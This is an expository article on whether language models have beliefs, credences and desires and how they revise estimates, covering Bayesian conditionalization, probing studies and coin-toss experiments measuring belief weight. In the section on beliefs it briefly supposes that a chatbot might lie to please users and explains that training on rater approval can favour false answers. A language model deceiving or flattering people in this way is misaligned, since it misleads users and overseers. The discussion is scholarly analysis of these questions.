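# Whether learned systems have attitudes that drive them to revise their beliefs

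## Beliefs, credences, desires and the rule for changing one's mind

Belief revision is a change in what someone believes, or in how confidently they believe it, in response to new information or reasoning. Philosophers have long asked how people ought to revise their beliefs and what moves them to do it. The same questions now arise for learned systems, which are AI systems whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. If a user asks such a model how likely it is that a certain bridge closed last winter, it may answer 0.5, then 0.8 once the user pastes in a local news report. It is easy to establish that the number rose, but much harder to establish whether anything in the system judged that it ought to rise or wanted it to be accurate, because that depends on what beliefs,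 judgements and desires are.

### Belief, credence and desire

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. That something is a proposition, the kind of thing a sentence expresses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) lists belief alongside desire, intention, hope and fear as propositional attitudes, stances that a person can take towards the same proposition. For example, someone can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or fear that it will. The stances that concern truth are called doxastic attitudes: belief, disbelief, suspended judgement, and the degrees of confidence in between.

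Most of the time, people hold their beliefs without using them. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this kind of belief a disposition, which is a readiness to do something when the circumstances are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never leaves its packet. A thing can therefore have a disposition without having a mind.

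Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The standard way to measure one is with a bet. If a person thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open, and her credence is 0.75. The measure is rough, since someone who hates gambling may refuse the bet however sure she is. Even in people, a high credence may not amount to a belief. A person with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that he will lose, yet still regard the matter as open and so not quite *believe* that he will lose.

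Desire is harder to define. The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. The definition mentions belief because otherwise a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The theory still has trouble with a nervous tennis player whose belief that a certain swing will produce a double fault makes him swing that way, though he doesn't want to fault. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or reward-based learning.

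As PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* notes, philosophers often use "desire" even more broadly, for any mental state that motivates. The term "desire-like state" (or "conative state") distinguishes this broad sense from cravings and longings. A desire-like state, such as a desire, intention or plan, has the role of moving its holder to change something rather than representing how things are.

### Direction of fit

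An example from Elizabeth Anscombe is the usual way to explain the contrast between beliefs and desires. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the end, both the list and the detective's record should match the contents of the basket. If both read "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the shopper made his mistake in the shop, and crossing out "butter" on the list would not fix it. The detective's mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. A belief is like the record because it should match the world, while a desire is like the list because its role is to make the world match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

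Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a causal claim. When it looks to someone as if it is not raining, a belief that it is raining tends to disappear, while a desire for rain tends to survive and to dispose her to bring rain about if she can. If Smith is right, giving way to contrary evidence is part of what makes a state a belief, and we can explain belief revision without adding a desire for truth. Helton and Flores, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, tie belief to revision more directly, arguing that something must be able to update its beliefs rationally to count as believing at all.

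Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's test fails. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The appearance dislodges her belief only if she takes it to be accurate, or at least to be evidence. But taking something to be evidence is itself a belief, so the test relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. Some desires also change in the way a belief is supposed to. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to win, but loses that desire when they start losing. Sobel and Copp argue that it does not help much to say instead that "beliefs should be changed to fit with the world", because one still has to say which state ought to dislodge the belief, and that state again must not itself be a belief.

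These are good objections to direction of fit as a definition, but it can still serve as a rough guide, which is how most people use it. The objections also apply to experiments on machines. If a system keeps its answer after receiving contrary text, that alone does not show that the answer was never a belief, because the system may have treated the text as the driver treats the puddles.

### Conditionalization

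Bayesian epistemology is the study of how credences ought to fit together and change. Its rule for change is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into steps. An agent first lists the possibilities and gives each a credence, so that the credences sum to 1. When evidence arrives, the agent sets the credence of every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by the same factor so that they sum to 1 again.

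Take the restaurant once more, seen from down the street by someone whose credences are these:

| Possibility | Before | After seeing the lights on |
|---|---|---|
| Open, lights on | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Open, lights off | 0.1 | 0 |
| Closed, lights on | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Closed, lights off | 0.4 | 0 |

Her credence that the restaurant is open starts at 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. She sees that the lights are on. The two dark possibilities go to zero, the other two double, and her credence that it is open is now 0.8. As a formula, with Cr for the old credences, Cr′ for the new ones and E for the evidence:

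Cr′(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E)

Here that is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Dividing by 0.5 doubles her credence in both "open, lights on" and "closed, lights on", so she still thinks the first is four times as likely as the second. The lights are on in both cases, so seeing them gives her no reason to shift credence from one to the other.

A coin of unknown bias makes a more instructive case. Let b be the chance that it lands heads, and suppose the observer starts with a uniform prior, which means that she spreads her initial credence evenly over every value of b from 0 to 1. Each toss now works like the restaurant lights. When a head comes up, the possibilities in which that toss was a tail drop out, so each value of b keeps only the fraction b of its credence, and the whole is then rescaled. After one head, a bias of 0.9 is nine times as credible as a bias of 0.1. After k heads in n tosses, the credence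 on each b is proportional to b^k × (1 − b)^(n−k), and the average of b under those credences is her credence that the next toss will be heads:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

She predicts as if she had seen one extra head and one extra tail before she began.

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses gets a credence of 2/4 from the formula, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty gets 21/42, so both are at exactly 0.5. If each then sees one more head, the first observer's credence rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second's to 22/43, or about 0.51. If each instead sees sixteen new tosses, twelve of them heads, their credences rise to 0.70 and about 0.57.

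So a credence alone does not determine how its holder will respond to evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. The two observers' beliefs have the same content, but one has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 40. For an ideal Bayesian, weight is the amount of evidence behind the belief, but one has to measure whether the same holds for a language model.

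The credences that conditionalization produces depend on the prior, the credences held before the evidence comes in. An observer who starts out certain that a coin is fair can watch a hundred heads in a row, conditionalize correctly every time, and still have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. The rule also doesn't cover changes of mind that come from thinking alone. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for fifty years. He rightly became more confident in his theory, though he had received no new data. No human being meets the standard in full, since it requires credences of unlimited precision and certainty about every truth of logic. Conditionalization is a norm for how credences ought to change, and many Bayesians treat it as an ideal to approach.

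One family of arguments for following the rule concerns money. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so they lose $5 whatever happens. They lose because their credences add up to more than 1, and similar arguments apply to people who fail to conditionalize. Another family concerns accuracy, or how close one's credences come to the truth. Both give a reason to follow the rule to someone who already cares about money or accuracy. The arithmetic itself can be done without caring about either, as when a pocket calculator divides 0.4 by 0.5.

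### How a language model produces and changes an answer

A language model is a large neural network, made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters. The network takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes it as patterns of numbers called activations. It then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a paragraph of reply.

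Training sets the model's parameters. An algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in an existing text, then slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, often by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific report of that name, says that efforts to improve AI systems increasingly focus on this later stage, called post-training.

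A model's answer can therefore change in three ways. More training can alter the parameters, and the change carries over to every later conversation. New text can alter the input, as the news report about the bridge did; this is called in-context updating, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. A researcher can also edit the activations while the network runs. Li and colleagues did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers computed from the average difference between a model's activations on coin records with 75% heads and on records with 25%. Adding the vector can shift the model's prediction even though the text contains no new toss. Because no new evidence supports the shift, it isn't belief revision as defined above, though it is still useful as a probe.

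Chalmers maps the older vocabulary onto this machinery. Standing attitudes, like the sleeper's belief about Paris, would be in the network's weights (its connection strengths), and currently active attitudes would be in its activations. On that mapping, the news report changes the model's active attitudes but not its standing ones. In a new conversation without the report, the model may well answer 0.5 again. Some products save notes from earlier conversations, but they use them by adding them to the input.

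The phrase "the model's credence" is ambiguous. For a coin toss, it can mean the probability the network assigns to "heads" as the next token, or the number the model writes when asked for an estimate. The two figures would match for an ideal observer but can differ for a language model.

### Three claims about a system that updates

When people say a system "changes its mind", they may mean that it is disposed to update, that it has an attitude about how it ought to update, or that it wants to be right. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the next.

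A thermostat is disposed to update its reading, which falls when an open window cools the room. Chalmers allows that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as a goal, although he doubts that either is an attitude in the ordinary sense. Any goal it has is about the room's temperature. Nothing in the device concerns the accuracy of its reading, so a thermostat with a faulty sensor will heat the house to the wrong temperature indefinitely.

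A spam filter updates in a richer way. It learns from the messages that users mark as junk, and it may raise its probability that a message is spam from 0.5 to 0.8 when the message contains a suspicious phrase. If its designers built it on Bayes' theorem, it may follow the Bayesian norm more closely on this narrow subject than its users do. But the filter only runs the rule. It has no state that represents 0.8 as what the evidence warrants, or 0.95 as an overreaction, though the engineer who chose the rule had a view about that.

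A detective learns that her suspect has an alibi. Her credence in his guilt falls, and she also judges that she ought to drop him as a suspect. This is an epistemic judgement, a judgement about what someone knows, is justified in believing or ought to believe. It is a further state beyond her credence, since she may recognize that the alibi should have lowered her credence more than it did.

Judging the evidence correctly does not settle what a detective wants. One detective may judge it correctly and mainly want the file closed by Friday. Another wants to know who did it, so she goes back to the pawnbroker and asks to see the ledger. On the action-based account of desire, a desire for the truth should make this kind of difference, because someone who wants the truth does what she believes will get her to it. A mere tendency is not a desire on this account, just as a tendency to stutter is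 not a desire to stutter. A spam filter's error rate may therefore fall month after month without the filter desiring accuracy.

Philosophers disagree about what an epistemic judgement is. Cognitivists think it is an ordinary belief about what one ought to believe, while expressivists think it is wholly or partly a desire-like state. If expressivists are right, a system that really made such judgements would already have something in it that pushes it to revise its beliefs. The following sections cover the disposition to update, then the judgement, then the desire to be right.

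## Whether the states of a language model count as beliefs

When the probability a model gives in its answer about the bridge rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model has revised a belief only if the 0.5 expressed a belief, or at least a credence. A publisher can correct a dictionary entry, and readers can learn from the correction, but the dictionary has no beliefs to revise. Whether a language model is more like the dictionary or more like its reader depends partly on what happens inside the model and partly on what a belief is.

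### Three theories of belief

On a dispositional theory, someone who believes that a bridge is closed is disposed to act as if it were, for example by taking another road and warning her neighbour. Interpretationism, a closely related theory associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, provided that the behaviour is complex enough to call for such an explanation. An interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, because a driver who takes the long way round may believe the bridge is closed and want to get home, or believe it is open and want to see the lake. Neither theory requires a particular mechanism inside the believer, but representational theories, such as those of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, do. On these theories, a belief that the bridge is closed is an internal state that represents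 the bridge as closed and helps produce behaviour in the way beliefs do.

The best evidence that language models have beliefs concerns representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) draws on an experiment in which Kenneth Li and others trained a language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate classifier that receives only the model's activations, to identify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was only 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations that seemed to encode a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This suggests that the model represented the board and used that representation to predict moves, rather than merely storing the list of moves and leaving the probe to work out the board.

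Representing a game board is not enough for belief, because beliefs are supposed to guide behaviour fairly steadily, and a chatbot's answers can change a great deal when the user rewords the question. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Perhaps every conversation creates a separate agent, so that the instance playing chess and the instance writing poetry have different beliefs and desires. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varying answers, and some of them are lies. The second reply needs independent evidence of that goal, since otherwise an interpreter could explain away any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein worry less that models mostly produce text, because a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They call the overall evidence on whether models have beliefs and desires inconclusive, and they keep that verdict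 in the published version (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026).

### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give a different reason for doubt in *Are Language Models Rational?* They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but argue that this does not make them beliefs, since imagining is also a way of representing. An accountant who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, but he has if he *believes* that he is the head chef. A false belief is defective even if it is useful. Philosophers say that belief aims at truth, or that truth is its standard of correctness. This "aim" need not be something the believer wants, just as a heart can fail at its function without wanting anything.

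In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the internal states of a model that has had only this training are supposed to help it match the probabilities in that text. If a simple but false picture of the world predicts the text better than an accurate one, the false picture is working as it should. True representations will often help with prediction, but only as a means to that end, and a state isn't defective merely because it isn't true. So none of the model's states has truth as its standard, and none of them is a belief.

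The chatbots that most people use are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher ones. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that truth can then become part of what the states are supposed to achieve, which would allow them to be beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, because the model's states would depend on what is in front of the camera, as human beliefs depend on perception. Developers could also pre-train a model on text chosen for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard of truth comes from what the states are supposed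 to achieve.

### Whether rewarding approval selects for truth

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can reward only what the rater *believes* to be true. If the raters all think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that agrees will get a higher reward than one that correctly says it is not. When the raters are right, true answers and answers the raters think true get the same reward, so the training distinguishes them only when the raters are wrong, and then it favors the false answer. Strictly speaking, then, RLHF selects for approval, and a state that reproduces the raters' mistakes is doing what the training shaped it to do.

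People may be in a similar position, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, since perception arguably connects us only with how things appear. But the parallel is imperfect. If a hiker and all her friends wrongly think the ice will hold her, she still falls through. Nothing comparable happens to a model when its raters share its mistake. In some training, though, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for code that runs correctly or a calculation that checks out. This works only where a machine can check the answer, and even then a program can pass all its tests and be wrong.

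The argument may also rule out human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to the claim that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts text. They point out that humans are partly products of a process that maximizes reproductive success, yet we track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that models track the truth in this sense. But if the process that shaped a state also fixes its standard of correctness, a human belief would be correct when it helped our ancestors reproduce, and by the same argument people would have no beliefs.

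A state's function is most naturally identified by its immediate job. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though natural selection favoured it because its owners left descendants. The same reasoning can be applied to pre-trained models. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training can select for states that track features of the world because tracking them helps to predict the next word. If so, a pre-trained model could have states whose function is to represent the world correctly, and fine-tuning would not be necessary for belief. The argument of Hofweber and colleagues is a good reason not to infer belief from successful prediction, but it doesn't establish that pre-trained models have no beliefs.

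### Arational models, irrational models and credences

Hofweber and colleagues hold that pre-trained models are generally arational, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms do apply to her and she violates them. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that gives both a claim and its denial a probability above 50% may be modeling the text accurately, but this becomes a fault once the standard is truth.

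If accuracy is the standard for a model's credences, they ought to obey the laws of probability. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial. One of the two is true and the other false, so the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is better whether or not the claim is true. James Joyce proved in 1998 that any credences that break the laws of probability can be replaced by credences that obey them and score better whatever is true.

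This presupposes that a model has credences. A model assigns probabilities to tokens, and the probability that "Paris" comes next in a text is not a degree of confidence in any claim. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They consider the model's possible continuations after the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and do the same for all the ways of dissenting. The credence is assent as a share of the two:

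cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose that after a question about the bridge, a model gives a probability of 0.60 to forms of assent, 0.15 to forms of dissent, and the remaining 0.25 to evasions such as "I cannot help with that". Its credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.8. The calculation excludes evasions because they indicate neither belief nor disbelief. It also excludes answers such as "I am quite sure", so that one can still ask whether a model's confident language matches its credence. A model's credences in a claim and its denial need not add up to 1 under this definition, so a model can be incoherent. The method assumes that the model's answers reveal what it believes, and it would fail for a model that lies.

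Even a clear contradiction would be hard to interpret, because a fine-tuned model was pre-trained on contradictory text. The contradiction might be a failure of rationality or a result of successful pre-training. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these explanations by training models from scratch on partly artificial text with a known amount of inconsistency.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

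Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it is useful to call an internal representation a belief. They propose four criteria that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. It matters because we attribute beliefs partly to explain the model's success. But an accurate probe may have found something other than belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used sentences without negations to train a probe that seemed to read from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probe wasn't detecting truth in general, because when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

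Coherence means that the representation conforms to logic and doesn't change with rewording. A model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but coherent credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1. However, properties other than truth can also meet this criterion. A representation of what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as a representation of what is true. The same problem arises with raters, since no test can separate truth from popular opinion on examples where the two agree.

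Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects, so a probe trained on cities also works on plants. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe later work that found two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. They consider the existence of a single "truth direction" still controversial.

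Use means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that picks an umbrella over a newspaper when asked what to carry in the rain. If a researcher pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then picked the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was using the representation. Use is hard to test more broadly because the effects of a belief depend on what else is in the system; for example, true beliefs help liars as well as honest speakers.

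A pre-trained model could in principle meet all four criteria, which concern what a state does, and still have no beliefs by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, which concerns what the state is for. Someone who wants to predict or monitor a model will mainly care about what its states do.

Friedman and Duede argue that probes alone cannot settle whether a state is a belief. Their main example is acceptance, or treating a claim as true for practical purposes. An engineer may assume that a cable is weaker than she believes it to be, because a mistake would kill someone. The assumption guides her calculations, fits with her other assumptions and may turn up in many different jobs, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake it for a belief. But her belief about the cable changes with the evidence, while her assumption also changes with the stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher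 has to vary evidence and stakes separately and see how behaviour responds. Goldstein and Levinstein had hoped that direct access to a model's activations would make up for the limited evidence from its behaviour. Friedman and Duede think that internal research can help, but only if studies of behaviour in many settings guide it.

### Whether reported probabilities guide decisions

Some researchers have tested use through models' behavior alone. Pal and colleagues (2025) examined whether models bet on events in the direction of their stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites them among researchers who report inconsistencies. But a bet can go in the right direction and still fit poorly with a stated probability of 0.6, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised stricter tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models descriptions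 of patients, asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation, and asked for a decision in a separate one.

One test is whether the reported probability contains all the relevant information behind the decision. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of a hundred patients and treats forty of them, and those forty are ill far more often than the rest. The model must have based its decisions on information that its reports left out. The other test is whether decisions shift in the right direction as the reported probability rises. Both tests are necessary, because a system that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first.

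The two tests establish whether a roughly rational agent could hold the reported probabilities as its credences and still make the model's decisions. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, since a doctor can act in good faith on a mistaken credence. The tests also assume nothing about what the model prefers, since a cautious doctor and a bold one may have the same credence and treat at different thresholds. Across four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions contained information missing from their reports, but that the gap was small for the strongest models.

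Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model's credence in each case is a single hidden number, which every answer reflects imperfectly, and ask how well that number predicts what the model will say next. Their cases concerned patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They asked for 16 different outputs for each of 500 cases in each domain. Some prompts requested a probability, and others a decision under a stated rule. Several of the rules were equivalent but worded differently. For instance, acting when the probability is above one third amounts to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.

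With the most capable models, a hidden number inferred from one group of answers predicted the others well. It ranked two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions remained accurate for kinds of rule and subjects the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The probabilities that models wrote down were fairly good measures of the hidden number, especially for the strongest models.

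For an interpretationist, this comes close to showing that capable models have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind. It also partly meets Friedman and Duede's test, because a single number predicted the answers even though the stakes varied from prompt to prompt, as one would expect of belief rather than acceptance. However, the stakes existed only in the wording. A representationalist has less reason to be convinced. If sixteen competent doctors each answered one of the questions, their answers would also tend to agree, and one number per patient might predict them quite well, even though the doctors share no mental state. It would be better evidence if editing a state inside the network moved all sixteen answers together.

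When a model reasons at length before it acts, it is harder to say which of its credences is relevant. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks a model's leaning among four moves, up, down, left and right, as it reasons. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The prompt alone already favoured some moves. When the model ended up choosing "right", that move had started with an average probability of 0.66, but when it chose "up" or "down", the chosen move had started at only 0.14. A credence measured at one moment may therefore not be the one that led to the action.

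### Whose beliefs they would be

Murray Shanahan and others have described chatbots as playing characters. An actor who plays a flat-earther can answer sixteen questions about the shape of the Earth consistently and believe none of his answers. Perhaps the coherent answers in these experiments show only that the model keeps its character consistent. This is a serious alternative, but the comparison relies on the actor's life offstage, where he acts as if the Earth is round, for example when he books flights. If a model has internal states that mark its character's claims as false, researchers can look for them. If it has nothing like an offstage life, it is less clear what someone would be denying by calling its beliefs "merely simulated".

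Beliefs might belong to the underlying model, to the instance in a single conversation, or to a character that appears in many conversations. Smolin and Wilder tested part of this by letting a model reason for a while and then splitting the conversation into branches that answered separately. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it can be useful to attribute them to the instance. The choice matters for belief revision because text a user pastes in can change the instance's beliefs but not the underlying model's.

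Deflationists deny that language models have any mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two of their arguments. One compares a model to a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. She probably hasn't learned arithmetic, and a model that succeeds only when questions are worded in certain ways probably lacks the ability it seems to have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive tokens rather than letters. People, too, often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah's. The reply is fair where there is independent evidence of another cause, as there is with tokens, but without it, repeated failures should count as a sign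 that the model lacks the ability.

The other argument is that a system trained on human writing will talk as if it had beliefs whether or not it has any. This is a strong reason not to take a chatbot's "I believe" at face value. It has less force against experiments that edit activations or compare decisions, which don't depend on how the model describes itself. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that belief demands much less of a system than consciousness does, so the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs gives some reason to think that models have them, though further evidence could defeat it.

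### Beliefs that cannot change

Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to revise their beliefs rests on an argument from a 2018 paper. Goldstein and Levinstein set out the argument in two steps. First, anyone who believes something is obliged to give it up when faced with strong contrary evidence. Second, nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. So anyone who believes something must be able to give it up.

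This seems to count against language models having beliefs, because no conversation changes what their parameters store. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that in-context updating does change a model's active states, so these could be beliefs even if the stored states are not. This would be an odd reversal of the human case, in which a stored belief, such as a sleeping person's belief about Paris, is as good an example of belief as any.

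Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful. They hold that the Bayesian norm for revising beliefs does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model, and because fine-tuning and editing alter it from the outside. But they also say that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a news report in a model's input looks very much like this kind of evidence.

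Stubborn human beliefs are the main difficulty for Helton's argument. Someone with Capgras delusion may go on believing that an impostor has replaced his wife, whatever evidence he sees. If that is a belief, and he really cannot give it up, Helton is wrong. One could reject the claim that obligation requires ability, since a gambler who has lost borrowed money still owes it even if he cannot repay it. Helton's defenders could reply that the man has the ability to revise his belief but something is blocking it, much as salt coated in wax is still soluble. That reply would also apply to machines, so a model's failure to change one answer cannot show that it is unable to revise. Researchers have to vary the evidence across many questions and measure how much the answers change.

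## How language models change their estimates when evidence arrives

Coin tosses are a good first test of how much a model's answers change with new evidence, because anyone can calculate exactly how much they should change. Li and colleagues used them to test nine open-weight models (models with published parameters), ranging from 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model read that a coin had a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads, received some information about the coin, and gave a prediction. Li and colleagues then added new tosses and asked again. The prompts contained no arguments against the model's answers and no hints about a preferred answer.

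### Several ways to describe one coin

The initial information about the coin came in four written forms. A record lists every toss in order, as a string of H's and T's. A summary gives only the totals, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. A told rate is a source's report of the chance of heads, such as 0.75, along with how often the source's earlier reports were accurate. An instruction tells the model to assume a particular chance of heads. A record and its summary should affect an ideal observer identically, since the order of the tosses doesn't matter if the chance of heads stays the same.

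Li and colleagues measured predictions using either the next-token probability of "H" or the number the model wrote when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. In the smallest models, the two measures disagreed. When the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses rose by 10 percentage points, the next-token probability of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rose by about 7 points, but its written estimate barely moved. When a source reported a rate 10 points higher, the written estimate rose by about 10 points, but the next-token probability barely moved. Whether this model appears to have learned from the 64 tosses therefore depends on which measure is used.

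Larger models' written estimates followed the records more closely. Those of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B followed them almost perfectly, although the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time when asked. Similarly, a person can see that a bowl of sweets is about three-quarters red without counting them.

### Measuring what a prediction is worth

To find the weight of a belief, meaning the number of new observations it is worth, Li and colleagues varied the old information and the new tosses separately. They then fitted a straight-line formula to the predictions that the model gave after the new tosses:

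p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here p is the model's prediction after the new tosses, π is the proportion of heads in the old information, κ is the proportion of heads in the new tosses, and c is a constant. The number a measures how strongly the old information still affects the prediction, and S measures how strongly the new tosses affect it. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight w of the old belief is:

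w = m × a / S

For example, an ideal observer might see 64 coin tosses and then 16 more. Her credence in heads on the next toss is then the total number of heads plus 1, divided by 82. If 12 of the new tosses are heads, her credence is 29/82 (0.354) when 16 of the old tosses were heads, and 61/82 (0.744) when 48 were. Raising π, the share of heads among the old tosses, from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore raises her credence by 0.39, so a is 0.39 / 0.5, or 0.78. If 32 of the old tosses were heads, her credence is 37/82 with 4 new heads and 45/82 with 12. Raising κ, the share of heads among the new tosses, by the same 0.5 therefore raises her credence by about 0.098, so S is about 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195, or 64, which is the number of tosses she had seen before the new ones.

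A model might instead have an a of 0.56 and an S of 0.35, figures typical of the three largest models when they estimated the chance of heads on the next toss. Its 64 old tosses would then have a weight of only 16 × 0.56 / 0.35, or about 26. Dividing a by S also corrects for a model that reports every probability too close to 0.5, because a and S then shrink together and the weight stays the same.

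### The same tosses are worth different amounts

For four of the nine models, 64 earlier tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the models read them as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 new ones when they read them as a summary. The weight should have been 64 in every case.

| Model | Record, asked for heads in next 100 | Summary, asked for heads in next 100 | Record, asked for chance on next toss | Summary, asked for chance on next toss |
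|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The wording of the question changed the weights a great deal, even though an ideal observer would give both questions the same answer, apart from the factor of a hundred. Larger models did no better overall. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

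To check whether the formula creates these differences, Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that doesn't use it. They picked out cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after a record of 64 tosses as after a summary of 64, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models tested this way, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary. In Qwen3-32B, the two moved about equally, though the table shows that this model treats records and summaries very differently when the question is about the next hundred tosses.

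The models' sensitivity to new tosses also depended on whether a line break separated them from the old record, even though a line break carries no information about the coin. An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses has a sensitivity S of about 0.20 to sixteen new ones. When the new tosses were on their own line, the sensitivity of next-token predictions was 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Qwen3.8-27B. When the same tosses continued the line of the old record, it fell to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 in Qwen3.8-27B.

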